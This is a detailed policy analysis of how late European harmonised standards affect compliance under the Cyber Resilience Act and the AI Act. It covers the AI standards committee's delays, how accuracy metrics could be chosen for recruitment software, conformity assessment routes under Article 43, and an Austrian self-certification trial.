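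Most of the new regulation has applied since January 2026, almost ten years after the ruling. Replacing the old standards will take much longer, because each product family needs new ones. Legislators therefore kept parts of the 2011 regulation in force until January 2040. Until the new standards are ready, the delay will continue to burden manufacturers, as well as builders who want comparable figures for newer products.

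### The Cyber Resilience Act: a gap that may still close

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, from operating systems to smart door locks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The main duties, on how secure a product must be, apply from 11 December 2027. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment on the same day, because the Act contains all their elements.

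In February 2025 the European Commission requested 41 standards from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the third official European standards body, which works mainly on telecommunications. The three bodies reported delays in December 2025. Seven months later, the Commission issued its *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026), which adjusts the deadlines. In a January 2026 training course, *From Policy to Practice* (2026), CEN and CENELEC had warned committee officers that changing a request takes a new request, and that "It is not a quick exercise!" They also explained that the standards bodies cannot offer a standard for citation after the request has expired.

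The draft sets three deadlines. Two general standards, on designing products according to their risks and on handling vulnerabilities, were due by 30 October 2026. Another 26, each for a type of product such as browsers or routers, are due by the end of December. The remaining 13, on general requirements such as secure default settings and protection of stored data, are due on 30 October 2027.

By early December 2026, the standards bodies had begun publishing standards. The first, on general cybersecurity principles, came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. ETSI had put 17 of the product standards out to public enquiry in August and expected final versions by December, Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*. That schedule is tight, because some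 of the enquiries ran until mid-November.

None of this creates a presumption of conformity yet. The Commission had cited no standard under the Act by 30 July 2026, according to *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, and its November announcement did not mention a citation. The guide expected the Commission to cite the standard on handling vulnerabilities, and the general principles to take longer. The first standard to be published may therefore not be the first to have legal effect.

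The 13 standards due in October 2027 would arrive six weeks before the duties apply. The Commission took about five months after publication to cite the radio standards and three months to cite the AI Act's first standard. At either pace, a standard delivered on the last permitted day would take legal effect in 2028.

The effect of a missing standard depends on the product. The European Parliament and Council (2024) allowed makers of ordinary products to assess them without any standard. "Important" products fall into two classes. Makers of class I products, which include password managers, may do their own assessment only if they have fully applied cited standards, common specifications or a European certification scheme. Class II products, such as firewalls, are more sensitive and need outside assessment or certification whether or not standards exist. A missing standard therefore matters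 most in class I, where makers must pay a notified body for an assessment they could otherwise have done themselves.

The timetable suits this arrangement, whether or not this was intended. The standards for particular products, which class I products need most, are due almost a year before the duties begin. Most of the late standards set general requirements. Makers of ordinary products can manage without them, but they will have to prove compliance without relying on a presumption of conformity.

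Today a manufacturer can assess the cybersecurity of a wireless router itself by following EN 18031-1 and requiring a password. On 11 December 2027 the rule that allows this ends, and the router becomes a class I product under the new Act. If the Commission has not cited the new router standard by then, and no other recognised route covers the product, the manufacturer will need a notified body to assess it.

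The Commission is preparing for that possibility. In June, according to the minutes of its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), it was suggesting ways to accredit assessors using alternatives where standards did not yet exist. It was also working out when a certificate under an existing EU cybersecurity scheme would give a presumption of conformity, and drafting a second request for standards on products outside the listed categories. Participants warned that competition for notified bodies could intensify, partly because makers of ordinary products may want an outside assessment too. Nemko described the same behaviour among radio manufacturers.

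Member states are supposed to have enough notified bodies in place by 11 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline. German industry has asked for a postponement until cited standards are available. The Commission granted one by itself for radio equipment, but it could not do so here because the date is in the Act, which only Parliament and the member states can amend.

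### Why some gaps closed and others stayed open

| Law | What was missing | What filled the gap | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment, from August 2025 | A few clauses of the cited standards | A one-year postponement, partial citation, notified bodies | Users, through the delay; makers of payment devices, through assessments |
| Medical devices, from May 2021 | All cited standards at the start | Uncited standards, guidance, some common specifications, a longer transition | Manufacturers; patients, through the risk of shortages and longer use of devices approved under old rules |
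| Construction products, after 2016 | Up-to-date cited standards | Old editions, individual assessments, then a new law | Manufacturers tied to old tests; builders |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Probably many of the general standards | Self-assessment for ordinary products; notified bodies and certification for others | Not yet known; class I manufacturers are the most exposed |

Postponement worked for radio equipment because the standards were nearly finished. CEN and CENELEC asked for at least nine months and took about eleven. The Commission controlled both the date of the duty and the citation of the standards, so it could coordinate the two. In construction, more time would have achieved little, because the Commission and the standards bodies disagreed about what made a standard acceptable.

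Applying the duty without cited standards was more reasonable for medical devices than it would have been for connected toys, because medical manufacturers and their assessors already had standards they both trusted, which lacked only the citation. In 2023, makers of radio equipment, including connected toys, had no standards written for the new requirements, so each company and assessor would have had to decide for itself what "state of the art" meant. Construction also had usable new editions of its standards, but manufacturers had no legal way to rely on them.

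Notified bodies can replace a missing standard only if there are enough of them. The 24 notified bodies for radio cybersecurity had a manageable task because most manufacturers could still assess their own products. In the medical sector, almost every risky device had to wait for a notified body, and legislators extended the deadlines by years. Notified bodies also need criteria to assess products against, so the Commission has had to look for alternatives under the Cyber Resilience Act before any products have been assessed.

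The most direct remedy seems to be for the Commission to write technical rules itself, but it has used this power sparingly. It has done so for a few narrow groups of medical devices, and it had no general power to do so for construction products until the 2024 reform. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) added common specifications to six product laws, including the old construction regulation, but only for an emergency in the internal market. A year's delay in finishing a standard would be very unlikely to count as one.

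## Why are the AI Act's standards late, and what will they leave open?

The Commission first asked for the AI Act's standards in May 2023 and gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, a little under two years. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and a reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 aims to cut this to four. JTC 21 finished its quality management standard, EN 18286, in just over three years, which was faster than usual but still late for the AI Act.

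### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC accepted the 2023 request (M/593), but by September 2024 they were reporting significant delays. The April 2025 deadline passed without a finished harmonised standard. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with an amended one (M/613). The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a new deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks away. It also gave the standards bodies up to two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could have arrived only about a week before the standards were due.

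The August deadline was probably a formality, because Commission officials had read every draft in February and knew how much work remained. In September, the committee told national officials to expect the first standards in the second half of 2026 (slides published as Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The high-risk duties were still due to start in August 2026, so on that forecast providers would have had almost no time to use the standards before the duties applied.

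In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee committees such as JTC 21, tried to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

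Skipping the vote also skips the revision that normally comes before it. Suppose a disability group points out during the enquiry that a draft on bias ignores applicants with gaps in their employment, and everyone agrees. Under the October measures, the correction would wait for the next edition, which JTC 21 would start immediately but which would need its own enquiry and citation. Until then, a provider could follow the uncorrected text and, if the Commission had cited it, benefit from the presumption of conformity. The Commission could prevent this by excluding the faulty clause from the citation, as it did with the password option for radio equipment.

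Another objection is that experts outside the small drafting group can comment on a nearly finished text but have less chance to shape it. Corporate Europe Observatory was already complaining that outsiders could not see who wrote the standards. CEN and CENELEC anticipated such concerns. They said that they had consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms, that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary. They did hold a formal vote on EN 18286, so skipping that step has not become routine.

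### Where each standard stands

The Commission's request covers ten areas. The table combines the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, with three CEN-CENELEC enquiry drafts: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282*. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Requested area | Article of the AI Act | Main document | Latest published status |
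|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Submitted for public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias | In development, July 2026 |
| Record-keeping | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted for public enquiry, 2026 |
| Information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
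| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development, July 2026 |
| Robustness | 15(4) | None on the July list | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | Submitted for public enquiry, May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

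The general standard on accuracy and robustness is the least certain. In November 2025, Portail Qualité listed it as prEN 18229-2. By July 2026 that number had gone to the draft on transparency, and no general standard on accuracy or robustness was listed. CEN and CENELEC may not have dropped it, because the list names only 17 of the committee's 35 projects. But the seller of recruitment software, who needs that standard more than any other, can't tell from the list when it will arrive.

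EN 18286 was published eight or nine months after its enquiry began and cited three months later. At roughly the same pace, the standards on risk management and cybersecurity, whose drafts reached enquiry in May, would be published early in 2027 and gain legal effect through citation that spring, well before the first high-risk duties apply in December.

The request expires on 28 February 2027, and CEN and CENELEC cannot offer a standard for citation after that. If the cybersecurity standard comes out on the forecast date, they will have less than seven weeks to offer it. They will be able to offer standards that are much further behind only if the Commission extends the request.

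### Why the work took so long

The committee began work on the requested standards before the AI Act was final. The Commission based its 2023 request on its own proposal for the Act, and legislators did not publish the final text until July 2024. The list of standards stayed the same, but the Commission had to rewrite the detailed requirements to match the final text. This explains some of the first year's delay but much less of the later delay, because the committee had the final text nine months before its first deadline.

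The committee's slides from September 2025 give other reasons: the subject was technically complex, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. People from more than 20 countries took part. The secretariat asked national standards bodies to help their newcomers and to send only high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus, which suggests that it had been receiving some that met neither condition. The slides don't show how much each problem delayed the work, but they do indicate that the wide participation critics want from the committee was one of the things that slowed it down.

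JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting international standards. The joint AI committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC had published 44 documents by July 2026, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states a preference for international standards where they fit. But the 2025 request allows them only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations.

The best-known candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, failed that test when the Commission compared it with Article 17, partly because the two define "risk" differently. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or rights. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which covers anything that might help or hinder the organisation's own objectives.

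Suppose the recruitment company lists two risks: a competitor may release a better product, and its own software may reject qualified women more often than qualified men. A management system built around the company's objectives could reasonably put the competitor first, but under Article 17 the competitor is irrelevant. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, but it lets them decide how much weight to give those effects, whereas the system under Article 17 must ensure compliance with the Act. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standard, EN 18286. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse many of its procedures, but they don't give the company a presumption of conformity.

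The European Commission's review of February 2025 found problems in the European drafts too, mainly in the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission told the Ombudsman that about a dozen officials from its digital department and the Joint Research Centre had read all the drafts against the checklist it uses before citing a standard.

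The level of detail matters because a clause such as "the provider shall test the system appropriately" would give an assessor no more guidance than Article 15 does. How the standards fit together is a legal problem as well as an editorial one. Under the June 2025 request, a standard that relies on another standard to meet a legal requirement may not claim to cover that requirement itself. This is probably why EN 18286 gives only a conditional presumption for risk management.

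The remaining cause is that good tests for AI are hard to specify. The request requires standards to reflect the state of the art, defined as good practice based on consolidated findings. This need not include research "still in an experimental stage". The checklist also calls for reproducible tests. A committee can easily meet both conditions for a plastic eye on a teddy bear. Meeting them is much harder for AI software, because the technology changes while the standards are being drafted. JTC 21 began work in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

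The order in which the standards are arriving suggests that this last cause will be the hardest to remove. The committee finished the standard on company procedures first, while general standards for measuring accuracy and robustness are missing from the July list. The first standard did have an advantage, since committees have written quality management standards for decades. The law is now settled and the new experts have gained experience, but neither change gives the committee an agreed way to test whether a program judges job applicants well.

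### What a finished standard may leave open

The accuracy standard may not contain a numerical threshold when it arrives. The 2025 request calls for specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, but it describes doing this by making providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels. The standard has to set metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". A committee could meet most of the request by setting out a good procedure for choosing a threshold and leaving the choice to the provider.

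The Act's own text works the same way. Article 9 requires providers to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit a high-risk system's purpose, then test the system against them. It also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges or by what measure. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later.

This leaves much for the provider to decide. Suppose the recruitment company tests two versions of its program on 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are suitable. Program A finds 60 of the suitable applicants and wrongly selects 20 others. Program B finds 90 and wrongly selects 110.

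| Measure | Program A | Program B | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 94% | 88% | A |
| Share of selected applicants who are suitable | 75% | 45% | A |
| Share of suitable applicants who are selected | 60% | 90% | B |
| Average of the success rates for suitable and unsuitable applicants | 79% | 89% | B |

Engineers use all four measures, and a provider could defend any of them. An employer who pays for every interview may prefer A, because it wastes few of them. A suitable applicant would much rather face B, since A rejects 40 of the 100 suitable people and B rejects only 10. Either choice would satisfy a standard that required the provider to choose a metric, justify it and record the reasons. Requiring the provider to consider applicants' interests would improve the standard, but somebody would still have to decide how many wasted interviews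 are acceptable to avoid wrongly rejecting one applicant.

The choice of test population can change the result even when the metric stays the same. Suppose the company repeats the test on a pool in which half of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, and both programs make mistakes at the same rates as before. Program A now judges 789 people correctly and program B 889, so B has the higher share of correct decisions, whereas A did in the first test. B overtakes A when more than a quarter of the applicants are suitable. A company that preferred one program could choose a pool on which that program scores higher, perhaps without realising it.

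An average can also hide who suffers the errors. Suppose that 90 of the 100 suitable applicants in the first test are native speakers of the language and ten are not. Program B could still find 90 people in total by finding 86 of the native speakers (about 96%) and four of the others (40%). With only ten people in the smaller group, the company also can't be confident in the 40% figure. A useful standard would therefore have to cover which groups to test and how many people to include from each.

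Sample size also affects whether anyone can tell that a system has passed. Suppose the standard did require programs to find at least 85% of suitable applicants. Program B found 90 out of 100, but with a sample that small, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. If it had found 900 out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 88% to 92%, and the company could claim a pass with some confidence. A threshold therefore needs a rule on how certain the provider must be of meeting it.

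Robustness is harder still to test, because the tester must also decide which problems to simulate. The recruitment company could take 100 CVs, change the layout of each without changing the content, and count how often the program's decision changes. Four changed decisions would give a result of 4%. The company could get a very different result by replacing words with synonyms, adding spelling mistakes or translating the CVs from another language. Nobody can test every possible change, so standard-setters have to choose some of them, and a program that is robust to those can still be fragile to others. They would also have to decide whether 4% is acceptable.

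There is a good argument for leaving these numbers out of a general standard. The toy standard can fix the size of its test cylinder because young children's throats are roughly the same size, but the harm from an AI system's wrong decision depends on what the system does. Missing one suitable applicant in ten might be tolerable in recruitment software, but few people would accept a safety component that failed to detect one in ten people who stepped in front of a machine. A single threshold for both would be too strict for the recruitment software or far too lax for the safety component.

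A procedure also constrains the provider more than it may seem to. If the provider must fix its metric, population and threshold before testing, it can't wait for the results and then pick the measure that makes its product look best. It must also publish its accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so customers can compare products, at least where sellers have chosen the same measure. And its written reasons give an authority something specific to challenge.

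Even so, the company would be setting its own threshold, and it has a commercial interest in a low one. Its protection under the standard will depend on Annex ZA, the table of legal provisions that a standard covers. The request ties the accuracy standard to Article 15(3), under which providers declare their metrics and levels. The duty to achieve an appropriate level is in Article 15(1), which CEN and CENELEC are to cover through the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards together. If Annex ZA lists only Article 15(3), the presumption of conformity will cover how the company declares its 60% or 90%, and the company will still have to show that the figure is high enough. If it also lists Article 15(1), an authority will have to presume that the company's chosen level is appropriate. That would be hard to justify for a standard that contains no thresholds, and the Commission could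 refuse to cite the row for Article 15(1).

### General standards and sector standards

Medical device standards combine a general procedure with specific numbers. Under ISO 14971, the sector's general risk management standard, each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Narrower standards supply figures for some devices. For example, ISO 15197, which covers the glucose meters that people with diabetes use at home, requires 95% of readings to be within 15% of the laboratory value when blood glucose is at or above 100 milligrams per decilitre, and within 15 milligrams per decilitre when it is lower. A committee could agree on those limits because it was considering one kind of device, one measurement and one group of patients.

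The Commission's request allows the same approach for AI, so CEN and CENELEC may write specifications for particular sectors and for certain biometric systems alongside the general standards. The draft on record-keeping already has a separate part for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It covers the four things that Article 12 of the Act requires these systems to record: the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review the results. The committee could be specific here because legislators already had been, which supports the consumer organisation BEUC's argument for more precise laws.

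So far, however, the committees have divided the subject mostly by technique. Besides the drafts on computer vision and language processing, the international committee is preparing one on tasks such as classification and recommendation. These should help with choosing a metric, because programs that classify things make similar kinds of mistakes, but they will help much less with setting the threshold. A camera that sorts fruit and one that detects people on a railway line could use the same vision standard, but they need different acceptable error rates, which only a standard for a particular use can set.

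EU legislators have encouraged more specific standards. *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges that late standards have made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amended Article 40(2) also requires the Commission to request joint standards. For AI in a medical device or a machine, a joint standard could serve both the AI Act and the sector's own law, and experts who already know which errors are dangerous in that sector could help write it. But the standards bodies can still refuse a request or take years to fulfil it.

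Recruitment software is less likely to benefit. It had no product safety law of its own before the AI Act, so no established committee had spent years debating which errors are acceptable. The same is true of several other listed uses, such as software that marks exams or assesses borrowers. The high-risk duties also apply to these uses eight months earlier than to the regulated products that already have sector standards to build on.

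## How can a provider show compliance before the standards exist?

If the Commission has cited no standard for a requirement, a provider must show that its system meets the requirement as worded. For most uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, the provider assesses this itself before sale. For biometric systems and some regulated products, a provider without a cited standard to follow can't do its own conformity assessment and must go to a notified body.

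### Arguing from the requirement itself

The provider makes its case for compliance in its technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates that this documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough clear information to check. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include a description of the risk management system, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the chosen performance metrics suit the system. A provider that has applied no cited standards must also describe in detail the solutions it used instead.

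Suppose the recruitment company wants to show that Program B, which found 90 of 100 suitable applicants, has an appropriate level of accuracy. In its risk records, the company could identify the harm as a suitable person losing the chance of an interview, and so justify measuring the share of suitable applicants found. It might then ask experienced recruiters to sort the same 1,000 CVs. If they found 82 of the 100, the company could argue that the program does better than the method it would replace. An authority could still reject the comparison, perhaps because the recruiters had only a minute per CV or the program's errors fell mainly on non-native speakers. Without a presumption of conformity, the company would have to answer any such objection.

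The same reasoning works for the other articles. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with outside tools and little human involvement. Most of the draft standards were still confidential and liable to change, so the paper starts from the Act's requirements and works out what any standard would have to address. For example, Article 14 requires human oversight, so a standard would have to deal with systems that take several steps without anyone's approval, such as a recruitment agent that ranks candidates and emails the rejections. The agent's provider could reasonably conclude, without waiting for a standard, that a recruiter should approve the rejections before they go out.

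A provider that reasons from the requirements can also find that its product should not be on the market. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Part of the difficulty is that Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes in a learning system are exempt if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment, but a provider that can't trace the changes can't show that they were planned.

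A provider can also use draft standards that have reached public enquiry as evidence of what the experts consider good practice. The provider still bears the burden of proof, as with uncited standards for medical devices, and the final text may differ from the draft.

### When a missing standard brings in a notified body

Article 43 sets the assessment procedure for each kind of high-risk system. Its current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The table shows who would assess three products if the high-risk duties applied in December 2026 and EN 18286, on quality management, were the only cited standard.

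| Product | Rule | With a full set of cited standards | With only EN 18286 cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening software | Article 43(2) | The provider | The provider |
| System that identifies faces in a crowd | Article 43(1) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | A notified body |
| Ride-on toy car with an AI emergency brake | Article 43(3) | The manufacturer, if it has applied the AI standards and the toy standards | A notified body |

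Article 43(2) requires the provider of CV-screening software to assess its own product, whether or not standards exist. The same rule applies to every other use in Annex III except biometrics. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and documentation against the requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance, and registers the system in an EU database. The first outsider to read the provider's argument that the software is accurate may be an authority investigating a complaint, perhaps years after the software began screening applicants.

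Article 43(6) lets the Commission tighten this rule by extending outside assessment to these uses, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. For now, the recruitment company does not have to wait for an outside assessor, but the missing accuracy standard leaves it uncertain about its legal position.

The face-identification system belongs to the biometric group, along with software that infers people's emotions or sorts people into categories from their biometric data. Under Article 43(1), these providers can choose between internal control and a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. They must use a notified body in any of these cases:

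- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has cited a standard with a restriction. The notified body then deals only with the restricted part.

The provider might argue that applying EN 18286 is enough to keep the choice because it is a harmonised standard, but an authority would probably reject this. Article 43(1), unlike Article 43(3), does not expressly require the standards to cover every requirement. But Article 43(1) concerns standards that help to demonstrate compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 covers only one sentence of those articles.

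The question will get harder as more standards arrive. Suppose the Commission cites standards for everything except accuracy. On a literal reading of the Act, the provider would have to submit the whole system to a notified body, because the Act does not limit the assessment when a standard is missing. If the Commission had instead cited an accuracy standard with a restriction, the provider would have to submit only the restricted part, so a flawed standard would leave it better off than no standard.

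The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and its certificate lasts up to four years. The body must be authorised to assess this kind of AI. In July 2026 the European Union introduced codes for these authorisations, including one for remote biometric identification and another for systems that process images and video. If the customer is a police force or an immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. These assessors have no cited accuracy standard to work from either. The provider therefore needs the same kind of argument as the recruitment company, but it has to persuade the assessor before it can sell the system.

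The toy car has a camera and an AI system that brakes to avoid collisions. Because the brake is meant to prevent injury, it counts as a safety component, and toy law is one of the product laws in Annex I. Like the teddy bear's maker, the car's manufacturer could normally assess the product without a notified body by fully applying the cited toy standards. The amended Article 43(3) keeps that option for products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. No manufacturer can do that yet, so the car needs a notified body even if its wheels, battery and plastics fully comply with the toy standards.

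The next sentences of Article 43(3) seem to support the opposite conclusion. They provide that a high-risk classification does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, and that the presence of high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to choose a notified body. A toy maker could argue that they restore the option of self-assessment.

Recital 20 suggests a narrower purpose. Legislators confirmed that manufacturers can keep relying on harmonised standards to comply with both laws, because a reader could infer otherwise from Article 6(1). Under that article, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires outside assessment, which could seem to mean that every such product must go to a notified body. The confirmation does not help the toy maker, because the standards for one of those laws are mostly missing.

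Finding a notified body may also be difficult. Bodies authorised under the product laws can also assess the AI requirements if authorities have already checked that they are independent and competent enough, but they must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes their temporary power as lasting 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for regulated products begin. The toy maker could avoid this problem more cheaply by replacing the AI with a simple sensor that cuts the motor at a fixed distance, which would probably take the car outside the Act.

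### Common specifications and guidance

The Commission could restore self-assessment for the face-identification provider and the toy maker by adopting common specifications. Article 41 allows this only if the Commission has requested a harmonised standard and at least one of four things has happened:

- No standards body has accepted the request.
- The standards bodies have missed the deadline.
- The standards do too little to address concerns about fundamental rights.
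- The standards do not comply with the request.

In addition, the Commission must not have cited a standard that covers the requirements, or expect to cite one "within a reasonable period".

CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline in August 2025, so the Commission has met the first condition. The second is that no standard is expected within a reasonable period, which the Act doesn't define. Whether the Commission meets this condition depends on the requirement. It would struggle to do so for cybersecurity, because a standard is forecast for publication in January 2027. It would have a better case on accuracy and robustness, because the July 2026 list of standards in preparation included no general standard on either.

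Common specifications would constrain providers more than standards do, because Article 41(5) requires a provider that departs from a common specification to justify that its solution is at least equivalent. Suppose the Commission specified that recruitment software must find 85% of suitable applicants. A provider whose software found 80% would have to explain what made up for the difference, so in practice every provider would start from the 85% figure.

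To use this power, the Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum and put the text to a vote by a committee of member states. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications.

In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. The Commission preferred standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and civil society. It said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also accepted that any alternative would have to be ready when the duties began.

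Guidance can help a provider argue that it complies, but it creates no presumption of conformity and doesn't change the conformity assessment procedure. Article 43 mentions only harmonised standards and common specifications, so a face-identification provider that fully followed Commission guidance would still need a notified body. But Article 99 requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account in their rules on penalties and enforcement, so an authority would probably find it awkward to fine a company for following them.

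The guidance listed in the European Commission's overview of the Act includes guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. Neither document covers how accurate recruitment software should be. In July 2026, legislators cited delays to standards, common specifications and "alternative guidance" among their reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

The European Union also set dates for some of the missing guidance. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must explain how makers of regulated products can fit the AI Act's duties into the risk and quality systems they already run, which leaves the toy maker a year to prepare. By 2 September 2027, it must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring AI systems after sale, which leaves the recruitment company three months. The recruitment company most needs the guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which the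 Commission must also write, but the amended text sets no date for them.

### Borrowing from other laws

A provider can sometimes reuse work it has done for another law. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 on two conditions. The system and its maker's processes must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity under that Act must cover what Article 15 requires. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

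This helps only a little for now, because the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are late too. The AI Act's duties for listed uses also begin nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties.

Under the AI Act, a system with a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers.

A provider can rely on the presumption in Article 42(1) without a standard or a certificate. If it trained and tested its system on data that reflects the setting in which customers will use it, authorities must presume that the system complies with the relevant parts of Article 10(4). A company selling CV-screening software in Portugal, for example, could train and test it on data about Portuguese jobs and applicants. The company would gain very little, because Article 10(4) is itself about matching the data to the setting,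 so it would have to show almost exactly what authorities would then presume.

None of these shortcuts appears in Article 43(1), so they would strengthen the face-identification provider's file without sparing it the notified body.

The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission cites machinery standards for those requirements, a machine that follows the AI Act's cited standards or common specifications is presumed to meet them. With only EN 18286 cited, a robot maker could use a standard for quality management but would have none for how reliably the robot must detect a person.

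For products still fully under the AI Act, such as toys, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already protects people at least as well as one of the Act's requirements. It can then limit that requirement. This could help the toy maker more than another standard would, because the company doesn't need a standard for a requirement that no longer applies to it.

### A trial of self-certification

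Researchers in Austria have tried assessing their own system without harmonised standards. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed the software behind an art installation, in which a webcam films a viewer's face and the film on the screen changes with the emotion detected. They used the AI assessment catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It covers six aspects of an AI system, and they applied two, reliability and fairness.

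Nobody was still developing the installation's original software, so the researchers rebuilt it to fix the faults they found. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but further tests showed the model barely distinguished between the four emotions. Even when it was right, it gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four categories of about 1.39 (ln 4).

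The photographs used to train the model also lacked information on race, gender or age, so nobody could check whether it treated groups differently. The researchers used software to estimate these characteristics, added a third collection of photographs and built a much larger model.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | About 27% | 78.7% |
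| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved model was right for nearly 70% of Caucasian faces and 62% of African-American faces. It was slightly more accurate for women than for men. For people aged 70 and over, it was right only 46% of the time.

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's criteria for both reliability and fairness. The work was useful because the questions led them to faults that the original accuracy figure had hidden, and they produced much of the documentation along the way. But the pass depends on a minimum accuracy of 60% and on accepting a gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups, and they give no reason for either figure. Accuracy for the oldest group was well below the minimum, which they accepted because they could not find more photographs of older people, who were not the installation's main audience.

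Some of the improvement is also hard to interpret. The researchers changed the photographs along with the model, so the two accuracy figures come from different tests. They counted the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, but if 78.7% is an average over all the model's answers, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points. The old one was underconfident. A notified body might have questioned this, but a company assessing its own product could easily record the higher confidence as an improvement.

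The researchers acknowledged that an independent assessment would have added validation, and that passing the catalogue does not establish compliance with the Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not one of the Act's conformity assessment procedures. Because emotion recognition is in the biometric group, Article 43(1) would have required them to use a notified body rather than self-assessment without cited standards or common specifications.

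## Should legal duties wait for the standards?

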